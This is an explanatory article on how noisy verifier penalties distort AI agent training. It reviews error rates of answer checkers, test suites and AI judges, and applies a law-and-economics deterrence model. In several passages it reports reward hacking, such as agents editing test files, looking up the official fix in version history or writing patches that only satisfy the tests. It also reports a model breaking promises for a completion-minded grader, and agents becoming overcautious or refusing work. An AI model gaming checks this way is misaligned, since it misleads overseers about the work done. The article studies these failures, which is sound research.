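# How noisy penalties from automated verifiers distort AI agent behaviour

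## Automated verifiers, penalties and the two ways they err

An automated verifier is a program or an AI model that judges an AI agent's output or actions and so determines whether the agent receives a reward or a penalty. Most current agents are language models that work through a task in steps, reading files, running commands, calling other software and acting on the results. Developers train agents on verifiers' verdicts because a program can mark thousands of attempts without a person reading them. Companies also use verifiers after training to monitor agents at work. Verifiers make mistakes, and an agent that learns from mistaken verdicts, or expects them, behaves differently from one that receives correct verdicts.

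Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. It searches the project's files, edits a function and submits the change, called a patch. A test suite then runs on the patched program, and the agent earns 1 point if every test passes and 0 if any fails. A monitor also checks each command as the agent works and deducts half a point for each one it flags as unsafe, such as one that deletes files unrelated to the task. A patch that passes every test earns 1 with no flags and 0.5 with one flag, and a patch that fails earns −0.5 with one flag.

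The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of this arrangement, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou used to train a coding model. The model gets the full task score only when its patch makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before. Rules deduct points for malformed tool calls, needless repetition and leftover debugging files, whether or not the patch works. An AI judge scores the whole run against a list of bad habits, such as changing code without first reproducing the bug.

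### Kinds of verifier

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) write a verifier as a function V(x, y), which takes a task x and the agent's output y and returns a reward. They compare it with an ideal verifier V*, which always returns the correct reward. V* is usually too expensive to use in training, or impossible to build, but it lets us define an error as a case where V and V* disagree. The reward from V* is the *intended reward*. The designer decides what V* should accept. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that if the designer cares about valid reasoning, a right answer reached by flawed steps should fail.

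An *answer checker* compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer. Crude checkers compare the text, so they may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". A *test suite* runs the agent's code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example, a short function that copies the code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. It also returns 0 if the run takes longer than three seconds, so a correct but slow program gets the same score as a broken one.

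An *AI judge* is a language model that reads an output and grades it, often against a rubric. Some judges receive more than the final answer. The one used for training in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also gets every tool call, so it can mark down an unsafe step even if the result looks acceptable. A *rule engine* applies fixed rules to the record of what the agent did, as Kuaishou's does to malformed tool calls. A *monitor* watches the agent's conduct and raises an alarm or deducts reward when it detects something unsafe. The term describes a function rather than a mechanism, so a monitor may contain a rule engine, an AI judge or a purpose-built classifier.

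### How a verdict reaches the agent

A *penalty* is anything that makes an outcome worse for the agent than the alternative. The monitor's half-point deduction and a fine are obvious examples. A score of 0 from the test suite is less obvious, but it usually works as a penalty in training too.

*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high reward. Previously, the reward came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that second model with an automatic check that gives a fixed reward for a correct output and nothing for an incorrect one.

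Many developers run RLVR with a method called *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it into four steps. The model produces several answers to the same prompt; the verifier scores each one; the method compares each score with the group's average; and an update makes better-than-average answers more likely and worse-than-average answers less likely. The comparison gives answer i, with reward r<sub>i</sub>, an *advantage* of

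$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

(plus a tiny constant in the denominator, to prevent division by zero).

Suppose the coding agent writes eight patches for the date bug and six of them pass. A passing patch scores 1 and a failing patch scores 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing patch gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = 0.58, and each failing patch gets −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. The update therefore pushes the agent away from the two failures even though neither received a negative score, and the push against a failure is stronger when more of the other patches pass. If all eight patches are correct and the test suite wrongly rejects one, the rejected patch gets −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each. With correct verdicts, all eight scores would have been equal and there would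 have been no update.

Kuaishou's team used PPO, an older method in which a second network learns to predict the reward and training compares the actual reward with that prediction. A reward of zero still acts as a penalty whenever the network predicted a higher one.

None of this requires the agent to know that a verifier exists. Turner (2022), in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward in such training reinforces the computations that led to it, and doesn't automatically give the model an interest in reward itself. On this view, a wrongful penalty makes the agent's recent behaviour less likely. GRPO gives the whole attempt one score, so the penalty also affects steps that had nothing to do with the verdict.

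Other agents foresee penalties and choose their actions accordingly. An agent told that every flagged command incurs a penalty may change its plan before the verifier has flagged anything. How it changes the plan depends on what it believes about the verifier, including the verifier's error rate. The economic theory of law enforcement studies people in this position.

The line between the two can shift during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents about what the grader (their term for the verifier) rewards, then gave the copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader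 that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On this test at least, the model became more sensitive to beliefs about its grader as training went on. Turner allows that training could produce a model like this but doesn't treat it as the default.

### Wrongful penalties and missed faults

A verifier can penalise acceptable behaviour (a *wrongful penalty*) or let faulty behaviour pass (a *missed fault*). A monitor imposes a wrongful penalty if it flags a coding agent for deleting a temporary folder that the agent created. A test suite misses a fault if it passes a patch that handles only the dates in the tests.

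| | Verifier passes it | Verifier penalises it |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable behaviour** | correct pass (rate 1 − α) | wrongful penalty (rate α) |
| **Faulty behaviour** | missed fault (rate β) | correct penalty (rate 1 − β) |

Each row adds up to 1: α is a share of all acceptable behaviour, and β a share of all faulty behaviour. A single number, *Youden's index*, measures how well the verdict separates the two:

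J = 1 − α − β

If a test suite rejects 10 of every 100 correct patches and passes 20 of every 100 faulty ones, then α = 0.10, β = 0.20 and J = 0.70. J is also the difference between the pass rates for correct patches (90%) and faulty ones (20%). A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, correct and faulty patches pass equally often, so the verdict carries no information. Below 0, faulty patches pass more often than correct ones. J scales both what an agent learns from verdicts with random errors and how strongly an announced fine deters. However, J doesn't distinguish between the two types of error, so α = 0.25 and β = 0.05 also give J = 0.70.

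α is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how common unsafe runs are. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured that share in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from agent safety monitors concerned safe runs. A monitor with α = 0.10 and β = 0.20 that checks 900 safe runs and 100 unsafe ones would raise 90 false alarms and 80 true ones. About 53% of its alarms would be false, although it would penalise only 10% of the safe runs.

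The names of the two errors are confusing because their meanings vary. A false positive is a wrongful penalty when the verifier is a monitor, because a "positive" is an alarm, but it is a missed fault when the verifier is an RLVR test suite or answer checker, because a "positive" is then a pass. In law, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, call convicting an innocent person a type I error and acquitting a guilty one a type II error. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, use the terms the same way, treating innocence as the null hypothesis, but warn that several earlier papers, including one by Polinsky and Shavell, reverse them.

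| Term | Law and economics | Agent monitoring | RLVR papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful penalty, α | type I error (usually) | false positive, false alarm | false negative (rate δ<sub>FN</sub> or ρ<sup>−</sup>) |
| Missed fault, β | type II error (usually) | false negative | false positive (rate δ<sub>FP</sub> or ρ<sup>+</sup>) |

J survives any of these conventions, because swapping the names of the two rates leaves their sum unchanged.

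### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same α and β can train agents to behave differently, depending on which outputs they misjudge. A *random error* is one whose probability depends only on whether the output is acceptable. The agent can't influence these probabilities, so the error rates stay constant through training.

A *systematic error* recurs whenever the output or the task has a certain property. In arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues made one checker reject correct answers that contained a particular formatting symbol, and another accept any answer that contained the word "python". With checkers like these, α and β can change during training, because the agent can learn to avoid or produce whatever triggers the error.

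In Kuaishou's training run, overfull disks slowed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which the agent's code runs, and 6–7% of attempts timed out. The slowdown probably had little to do with the quality of the patches, so these errors were close to random. A configuration bug flipped roughly another 6–7% of verdicts. These errors were more systematic because they came from verifiers that read the wrong settings. While building a benchmark, Huang and colleagues also had to remove tests so closely tied to the reference solution that they rejected correct patches with a different structure. An agent trained on such tests could learn to imitate the expected structure, which is harmless in itself but unrelated to fixing bugs.

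An *exploitable error* is a verifier's systematic failure to detect a fault, which the agent can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add that, in practice, the agent has to trigger this failure often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

*LEGO-RL* (2026), a report on training coding agents, shows why it matters whether an agent can exploit a grader's error. On 2.5% of tasks the grader itself applied the reference patch, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work. This was a serious defect, but it gave the agent no trick to learn. Agents also edited the test files or read the project's version history to find the official fix. An agent can repeat those tricks on other tasks, and training reinforces them each time they succeed.

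### Four distortions

Verifier errors can make an agent too careful. If the monitor sometimes flags harmless deletions, the coding agent may stop deleting anything, or rerun every test after each small edit, which slows the work without making it safer. This is an example of *overdeterrence*, in which penalties cause more care, or less useful activity, than is best overall.

Errors can also push an agent towards too much risk. Care takes time and computation, and the agent gains little from it if careful patches fail almost as often as careless ones. The agent may also stop acting, because the monitor has no commands to flag when a task is refused. Once wrongful penalties are frequent enough, declining the work or handing it back to a human can score better than doing it well. If the designer penalises a refusal more than a flag, though, the agent has reason to carry on.

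The remaining distortion is gaming, where the agent earns reward by satisfying the verifier instead of doing the task. For example, it might write a patch that recognises the test dates and returns the expected results. Gaming requires an error the agent can exploit, whereas excess care, excess risk and inaction can arise even when every error is random.

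## How often verifiers err, and in which direction

How an agent responds to its verifier depends partly on the size of α and β. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of the errors depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. Answer checkers tend to reject good answers, test suites tend to accept bad programs, and AI judges tend to accept bad answers. There are large exceptions, especially among test suites.

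### Answer checkers

Measuring α requires answers that are certain to be correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, produced them by rewriting 4,990 reference answers to maths problems under rules that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, adding a line break or writing a fraction with a different formatting command. If a checker rejects one of these rewrites, the penalty is wrongful, and nobody has to review the answer to establish that.

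Xin tested four configurations of common checking software. A program that tidies the text and compares it accepted 95.2% of the rewrites. A cascade that tries exact text, then numbers, then symbolic algebra accepted 87.3%. The library Math-Verify accepted 79.9% in its default setting, which reads LaTeX (the markup models usually use for formulas), and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions.

Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's wrongful rejections in the default setting and 74.1% in the other. Both settings accept the fraction ½ in LaTeX but reject it when a full stop follows. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and judged the rest correctly. But a training system that scores a crash as 0 penalises the agent as if the verifier had rejected its answer.

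The scores of 53.8% to 95.2% are not strictly comparable, because Xin tested each of the four configurations only on the forms of answer that it claims to handle. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms, and without them the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%. Models add stray full stops less often than Xin's rules do, so 0.46 is not the α that an agent would encounter in training. The sensitivity to configuration does carry over to training, however. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a developer can change α a great deal by changing one option.

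*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers a reasoning model wrote to problems from four maths training sets. The standard was GPT-4o's judgement, which agreed closely with that of human annotators. The checkers accepted between 78% and 95% of the correct answers, so α was between 0.05 and 0.22. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4. On general science questions the checkers accepted only 35–58% of correct answers, so α was between 0.42 and 0.65.

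Almost everything the checkers accepted was correct. Their precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 0.99 or higher on maths. Precision depends on how many wrong answers the checker sees as well as on β, the share of those it accepts, so a precision of 0.99 does not imply that β is 0.01. For example, a checker might accept 90% of correct answers with a precision of 0.99. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 450 of them and about 4.5 of the 500 wrong ones, so β is about 0.01. If 950 are correct, it accepts 855 of them and about 8.6 of the 50 wrong ones, so β is about 0.17.

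The best-known figure for wrongful rejections comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined 226,000 answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Like Yan and colleagues' figure for false alarms, this is a share of rejections, not α, though the two are easily confused. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was natural language in either the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

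Xu and colleagues also measured wrongful rejections during training, which few of these audits do, and found that they averaged about 20% of all attempts. Only correct attempts can be wrongly rejected, so α, the share of correct attempts that were rejected, was at least about 0.20. This may be higher than usual because the team chose questions on which earlier models had low recorded pass rates, which can be a sign that the answers are hard to check. Xu's and Huang's teams both later added a second check for rejected answers.

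Answer checkers also accept wrong answers, occasionally in a very regular pattern. The cascade in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It therefore rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Across the 1,287 off-by-one answers it judged, β was 0.16, which averages a rate of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The other three configurations accepted no off-by-one answers.

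### Test suites

A test suite can catch a fault only if some test exercises the faulty behaviour, so a suite with few tests misses many faults. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and found that measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%.

For larger tasks, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug fixes from real software projects. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix to compare their behaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 22.4% of the tasks had at least one patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 57.8%.

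Gupta and Joshi give 28.5% for the first of these figures, which comes from an earlier version of Rajan's paper. The November 2026 revision removed three tasks whose supposed exploits turned out to be the correct fix. Even the revised figures are too high, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be a good fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers them to 8.2% and 21.8%. None of these percentages is a β, because a task counts if even one bad patch passes, however many others the tests reject.

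Rajan's check of real training data is more informative about what agents get rewarded for. Developers had trained a coding agent on patches that passed their tests, and Rajan ran 873 of these that differed from the reference fix. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. One patch loaded only 400 of the 589 modules it should have loaded. With a second AI reviewer, the figure is 6.4% if both must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if either is enough. In a newer data set from Nvidia, the figure was 2.3%. No person labelled these cases. Zhang (2026) says in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a static audit can find many leaky suites with few resources before training starts.

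The evidence so far fits the rough guide, but tests from real projects also reject many correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, in which at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, which are more likely to have such tests. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected.

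OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. An automated pipeline flagged 200 as broken, and experienced engineers identified 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some were too strict and others too vague or misleading, so the total is little help in estimating α or β separately. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that tests for short exercises err by accepting wrong solutions. For tests taken from real projects, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are both common, and these audits don't establish which is more common.

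Tests written by models are more likely to reject correct programs. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for extra tests that would block the bad patches. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix, for reasons such as wrong import paths or assertions that reversed the documented behaviour. Adding one such test to a suite can make it reject every correct patch for that task. Running each new test on the reference fix first catches this error, but it doesn't catch tests that also accept the bad patch, as some of the remaining tests did. Rajan cites another study, *SWEPatchTest*, in which only 9.21% of model-written suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

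### AI judges

The cleanest comparison between a language model judge and a rule-based checker comes from Cai and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. The judge rejected correct answers somewhat more often than the checker did, and accepted wrong answers far more often.

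Judges that grade against a rubric also give undeserved credit more often than they withhold deserved credit. In another study in the survey, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%, measured against a panel of stronger models. On science rubrics the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Rajan also used a judge to decide whether a new test would block a bad patch. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong.

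By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to spot. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between specialised and general-purpose models on about 4,000 university-level and competition questions with human labels. Models trained specifically to verify answers were the most accurate, reaching 96.48% in chemistry, but they missed valid variants of the correct answer. General-purpose models recognised more of these variants, at a higher risk of accepting wrong answers. It seems that training a model to verify answers can give it some of the rigidity of an answer checker.

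### Why errors cluster

An average α of 0.10 could mean that every correct answer has a 10% chance of rejection, or that the verifier rejects every correct answer on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest. Real verifiers are often closer to the second case because many of their errors are systematic. For example, a checker that can't parse intervals will fail on every question whose answer is an interval.

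Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering in 24,998 groups of eight answers, each group written by a small model in response to one prompt. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53, where 0 would mean no clustering and 1 would mean that the verdicts in a group are all right or all wrong together. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective group size:

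$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + (8-1) \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Eight verdicts average out the verifier's errors about as well as 1.7 independent verdicts would. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the checker rejects them all, their scores are equal, so under GRPO the agent learns nothing from the prompt.

Clustering varied with the form of the answer. The correlation was 0.09 for answers with trailing whitespace, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Presumably the model leaves a stray space in only some of its answers to a question, whereas a question whose answer is a square root tends to get square roots in all eight answers. But the answers in a group also share a prompt, and some prompts are harder to grade than others. Xin did not separate the two effects, so 0.53 probably overstates the effect of format.

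### Why error rates shift as the agent improves

A verifier's error rate depends partly on the agent it checks. Huang and colleagues found that one rule-based checker accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models. They attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are harder for rules to match.

The shift can be much larger for AI judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. β therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the judge had never rejected a correct solution, J would have been only 0.17 on the stronger model's solutions.

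Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that each had got wrong at least once, because the stronger model may fail only on hard problems, which may be harder to judge. Their explanation for why strong models' errors are harder to catch is that weak models contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while strong models make a mistake early on and then reason from it consistently.

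Problem difficulty mainly affected α. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on hard problems they often rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in the same study rejected 0.6% of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. An agent that improves and moves on to harder tasks could therefore face a judge that makes both kinds of error more often.

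These studies compare different models, though, rather than one model at different stages of training. Xu and colleagues report that the share of training questions with at least one wrongful rejection rose to about half, but that share is cumulative and can't fall, so its rise isn't evidence that α rose. Rajan's figures are suggestive because they rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when the tests stayed the same and only the attacker improved.

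Developers keep finding new faults after training starts. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the model's developers audited their training environments beforehand and still merged 305 fixes during the run. Developers can't rely on rewards to reveal such faults, because a wrong output that the verifier accepts looks like a success. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during training is in general not enough to detect these errors, and that separate audits of correctness can supply the missing information.

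The table below lists the rates for answer checkers and judges. Where only one rate is available, J is at most 1 minus that rate. Rates measured on fixed outputs may not hold during training. The figures above for test suites and monitors are shares of tasks, passes or alarms, so α and β can't be calculated from them.

| Verifier and material | α | β | J | Outputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
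| Four checker configurations, rewritten maths answers | 0.05–0.46 | 0 for three, 0.16 for one (off-by-one answers only) | at most 0.54–0.95 | fixed | Xin |
| Three rule-based checkers, maths | 0.05–0.22 | unknown | at most 0.78–0.95 | fixed | Huang and colleagues |
| Three rule-based checkers, general science | 0.42–0.65 | unknown | at most 0.35–0.58 | fixed | Huang and colleagues |
| Prime Verifier, hard maths questions | at least 0.20 | unknown | at most 0.80 | during training | Xu and colleagues |
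| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | fixed | Cai and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 | fixed | Cai and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, maths | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.59 | fixed | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.83 | fixed | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.76 | fixed | Gupta and Joshi |
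| Qwen2.5-72B judging Llama-3.1-8B, maths | unknown | 0.32 | at most 0.68 | fixed | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B judging Qwen3-32B, maths | unknown | 0.83 | at most 0.17 | fixed | Zhou and colleagues |

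## Why both errors weaken a penalty when the choice is to comply or not

When a developer announces a penalty for breaking a rule, an agent that understands the announcement can calculate whether it would still benefit from breaking the rule. That depends on what the agent would gain, how large the penalty is and how well the verifier distinguishes compliance from violation. Economists worked out this relationship for criminals and courts.

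In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) modelled law enforcement as a choice of how severely to punish and how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of conviction. Harris (1970) extended the model to include the conviction of innocent people, and Png (1986) modelled how both errors affect the decision to offend. Rizzolli and Stanca trace this history and set out the model used here, with different symbols for the error rates.

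### The condition for complying

Suppose an agent starts with w and can gain g by breaking a rule. The verifier imposes a penalty f when it detects a violation, and the agent keeps g whether or not it is penalised. For the coding agent, the rule might forbid editing the test files, and g would be the value of the work it saves by editing them.

If the agent breaks the rule, the verifier penalises it with probability 1 − β, so on average it ends up with

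$$w + g - (1-\beta)f$$

If the agent complies, the verifier still penalises it with probability α, which leaves it on average with

$$w - \alpha f$$

It does better by complying if the second amount is larger than the first:

$$w - \alpha f > w + g - (1-\beta)f$$

The w on each side cancels. Moving both penalties to the left gives

$$f(1 - \alpha - \beta) > g$$

The bracket is J, the amount by which breaking the rule raises the chance of a penalty. To deter the agent, f must exceed g/J. The table lists this threshold for g = 10, and its last column gives αf, a compliant agent's average loss when f is at the threshold.

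| α | β | J | f must exceed | Average loss from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no penalty is enough | – |

The second and third rows need the same penalty because the agent's choice depends only on the difference in value between breaking the rule and complying. Missed violations raise the value of breaking the rule, while wrongful penalties leave that value unchanged but lower the value of complying. A penalty of f = 12 is too low in both cases. If the verifier misses 30% of violations and makes no other mistakes, breaking the rule is worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 and complying is worth 0. If it penalises 30% of compliant behaviour and catches every violation, breaking the rule is worth 10 − 12 = −2 and complying is worth −0.3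 × 12 = −3.6. Breaking the rule is worth 1.6 more than complying in both cases.

Png's equivalence result is that if the agent is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it values a gamble at its average outcome, an extra percentage point of α weakens deterrence exactly as much as an extra percentage point of β. Rizzolli and Stanca restate this in terms of people, saying that convicting one more innocent person is as bad for deterrence as acquitting one more guilty person, but that is right only if the two groups are the same size. If a monitor checks 900 compliant runs and 100 violations, one percentage point of α is nine wrongful penalties, while one percentage point of β is one missed violation.

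The two errors are equivalent only in their effect on deterrence. Only wrongful penalties harm a compliant agent, and when both error rates are 0.4, it loses 20 on average, twice what it could have gained by cheating. This gives the agent a good reason to decline the task if it can, an option the comply-or-not model leaves out.

The required penalty rises slowly at first and then very fast. When J falls from 0.7 to 0.6, f has to go up by 2.4. When J falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it has to go from 50 to 100. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker had a J of 0.90 and the language-model judge 0.50, which would correspond to penalties of 11.1 and 20. Qwen2.5-72B, with a J of at most 0.17 on the stronger model's solutions, would need a penalty of at least 59. (Those verifiers were marking maths answers, so the figures only give a sense of scale.)

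When α and β add up to one, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the agent's choice. Suppose a verifier misses 80% of violations and penalises 20% of compliant behaviour. The agent then faces a 20% chance of a penalty whatever it does. A fine of 1,000 costs it 200 on average either way, so its choice depends only on g. If the rates add up to more than one, the agent is more likely to be penalised for complying than for violating, and a bigger fine makes it more inclined to break the rule.

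The same condition applies when the penalty is a withheld reward. Suppose a test suite awards 1 point for a pass, and the agent can write a careful patch or a careless one that is certain to be faulty. The agent counts the extra effort of the careful patch as a loss of c points. The careful patch passes with probability 1 − α and the faulty one with probability β, so care raises the expected score by J and is worthwhile only if J > c. The withheld point corresponds to f and the saved effort to g. With J = 0.5, an agent that counts the extra effort as a loss of 0.6 points would submit the careless patch.

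### Risk aversion and loss aversion

A *risk-averse* agent prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists usually represent this with a utility function U that gets flatter as wealth rises, so losing 10 lowers utility more when the agent has less. For such an agent, wrongful penalties weaken the penalty more than missed faults do.

The reason is where on the curve each error falls. A wrongful penalty takes a compliant agent from w down to w − f. A missed fault spares a rule-breaker the drop from w + g to w + g − f. Both drops have size f, but the rule-breaker has the gain g as a cushion, and the compliant agent doesn't. The compliant agent's drop is therefore on a steeper part of the curve:

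$$U(w) - U(w-f) > U(w+g) - U(w+g-f)$$

The left side is how much each unit of α lowers the value of complying, and the right side is how much each unit of β raises the value of breaking the rule.

Suppose the agent's utility U is the square root of its wealth, it starts with w = 20, and it gains g = 10 by breaking the rule. If β = 0.3 and there are no wrongful penalties, the penalty f must exceed 13.7 to deter it. This is slightly less than the 14.3 a risk-neutral agent requires, because the agent dislikes the risk of getting caught. If α = 0.3 and no faults are missed, complying is the risky choice, and f must exceed 16.2. With a starting wealth of 100, the two thresholds are 14.1 and 14.5, so the asymmetry depends on the stakes being large relative to starting wealth.

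The asymmetry also depends on the gain and the penalty being the same kind of thing. Nicita and Rizzolli's *In Dubio Pro Reo. Behavioral Explanations of Pro-defendant Bias in Procedures* considers crimes whose gain is not money, such as homicide. If that gain adds directly to the offender's utility, it does not reduce the utility lost to a fine. Both errors then apply to the same drop, from U(w) to U(w − f), and Png's symmetry returns. Rizzolli and Tremewan's *Wrongful convictions and non-monetary sanctions* (2015) derives the same symmetry for a punishment that isn't money, such as forced work.

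*Loss aversion*, a separate idea, is people's tendency to judge outcomes against a reference point, usually what they have now, and to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Nicita and Rizzolli cite Tversky and Kahneman's estimate that losses count about 2.25 times as much. Suppose g and f are both 10 and the agent is otherwise risk-neutral. If the verifier misses half of all violations and makes no other errors, breaking the rule gives an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing, which is worth 5 more than complying. Now suppose it catches every violation but also penalises half of all compliant behaviour. A rule-breaker always ends up where it started, while a compliant agent has an even chance of losing 10. With losses weighted at 2.25, that chance is worth −11.25, so wrongful penalties give the agent more than twice as strong a reason to break the rule as missed violations do.

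Two further effects could widen the difference. People tend to overweight small probabilities, and Nicita and Rizzolli note that a reasonably careful court is less likely to convict wrongly than correctly, so people exaggerate the chance of a wrongful conviction more. Rizzolli and Stanca suggest that people may also object to wrongful punishment in itself. Punishing someone who followed the rule undermines it as a guide to conduct, while an acquittal does not.

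### Two theft experiments

Rizzolli and Stanca tested these ideas on 192 students at the University of Milan–Bicocca. Each student decided whether to take €10 from an anonymous partner. A student who stole kept the money but paid a €10 fine if caught, and a student who didn't steal could still be fined by mistake. The experimenters told students the probability of a fine for each choice. They didn't mention that the partner had €15, because they wanted to keep concerns about inequality out of the decision.

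In the first study, 48 students made the choice ten times under varying conditions and learned the outcomes only at the end. A random draw then selected one round for payment. Each student started a round with €10 in the four conditions below:

- With no errors, 29.2% stole.
- With β = 0.5 and α = 0, 81.3% stole.
- With α = 0.5 and β = 0, 86.5% stole.
- With both rates at 0.25, 77.1% stole.

Errors of either type made theft far more common. All three noisy conditions have J = 0.5, so theft earned €5 more than honesty on average in each. With no errors, the fine cancelled the gain, and a risk-neutral student who cared only about money would have been indifferent. The five-point gap in theft rates between the wrongful-fine and missed-theft conditions is in the direction risk aversion predicts, but it was only marginally significant (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test).

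The second study used 144 new students, each of whom made a single choice in one condition. This time, 91.7% stole when fines could be wrongful, compared with 75.0% when thefts could be missed (p = 0.03). To find out why, the experimenters added two conditions with different starting amounts, also used in the first study. Whatever the shape of U, a student with €20 who faces α = 0.5 stands to gain the same utility from stealing as a student with €10 who faces β = 0.5. The same is true of a student with €10 who faces α = 0.5 and a student with nothing who faces β = 0.5.

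| α | β | Starting amount | Utility gained by stealing | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | €10 | ½[U(20) − U(10)] | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | €20 | ½[U(20) − U(10)] | 77.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | €10 | ½[U(10) − U(0)] | 91.7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | €0 | ½[U(10) − U(0)] | 94.4% |

Theft rates depend on the utility gain and hardly at all on the type of error. When Rizzolli and Stanca held the utility gain constant, wrongful fines and missed thefts no longer differed in their effect on theft in either study. Ordinary risk aversion was enough to explain the original difference, and they found no sign that loss aversion or a special dislike of wrongful punishment added to it.

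With 36 students per condition, that last result isn't very precise. The estimated effect of error type in the second study was zero with a standard error of 6 percentage points, so a real difference of about 10 points in either direction remains possible. The experiments show that errors weaken deterrence a great deal, but they used only one level of noise, J = 0.5, so they don't test whether the required penalty rises as g/J.

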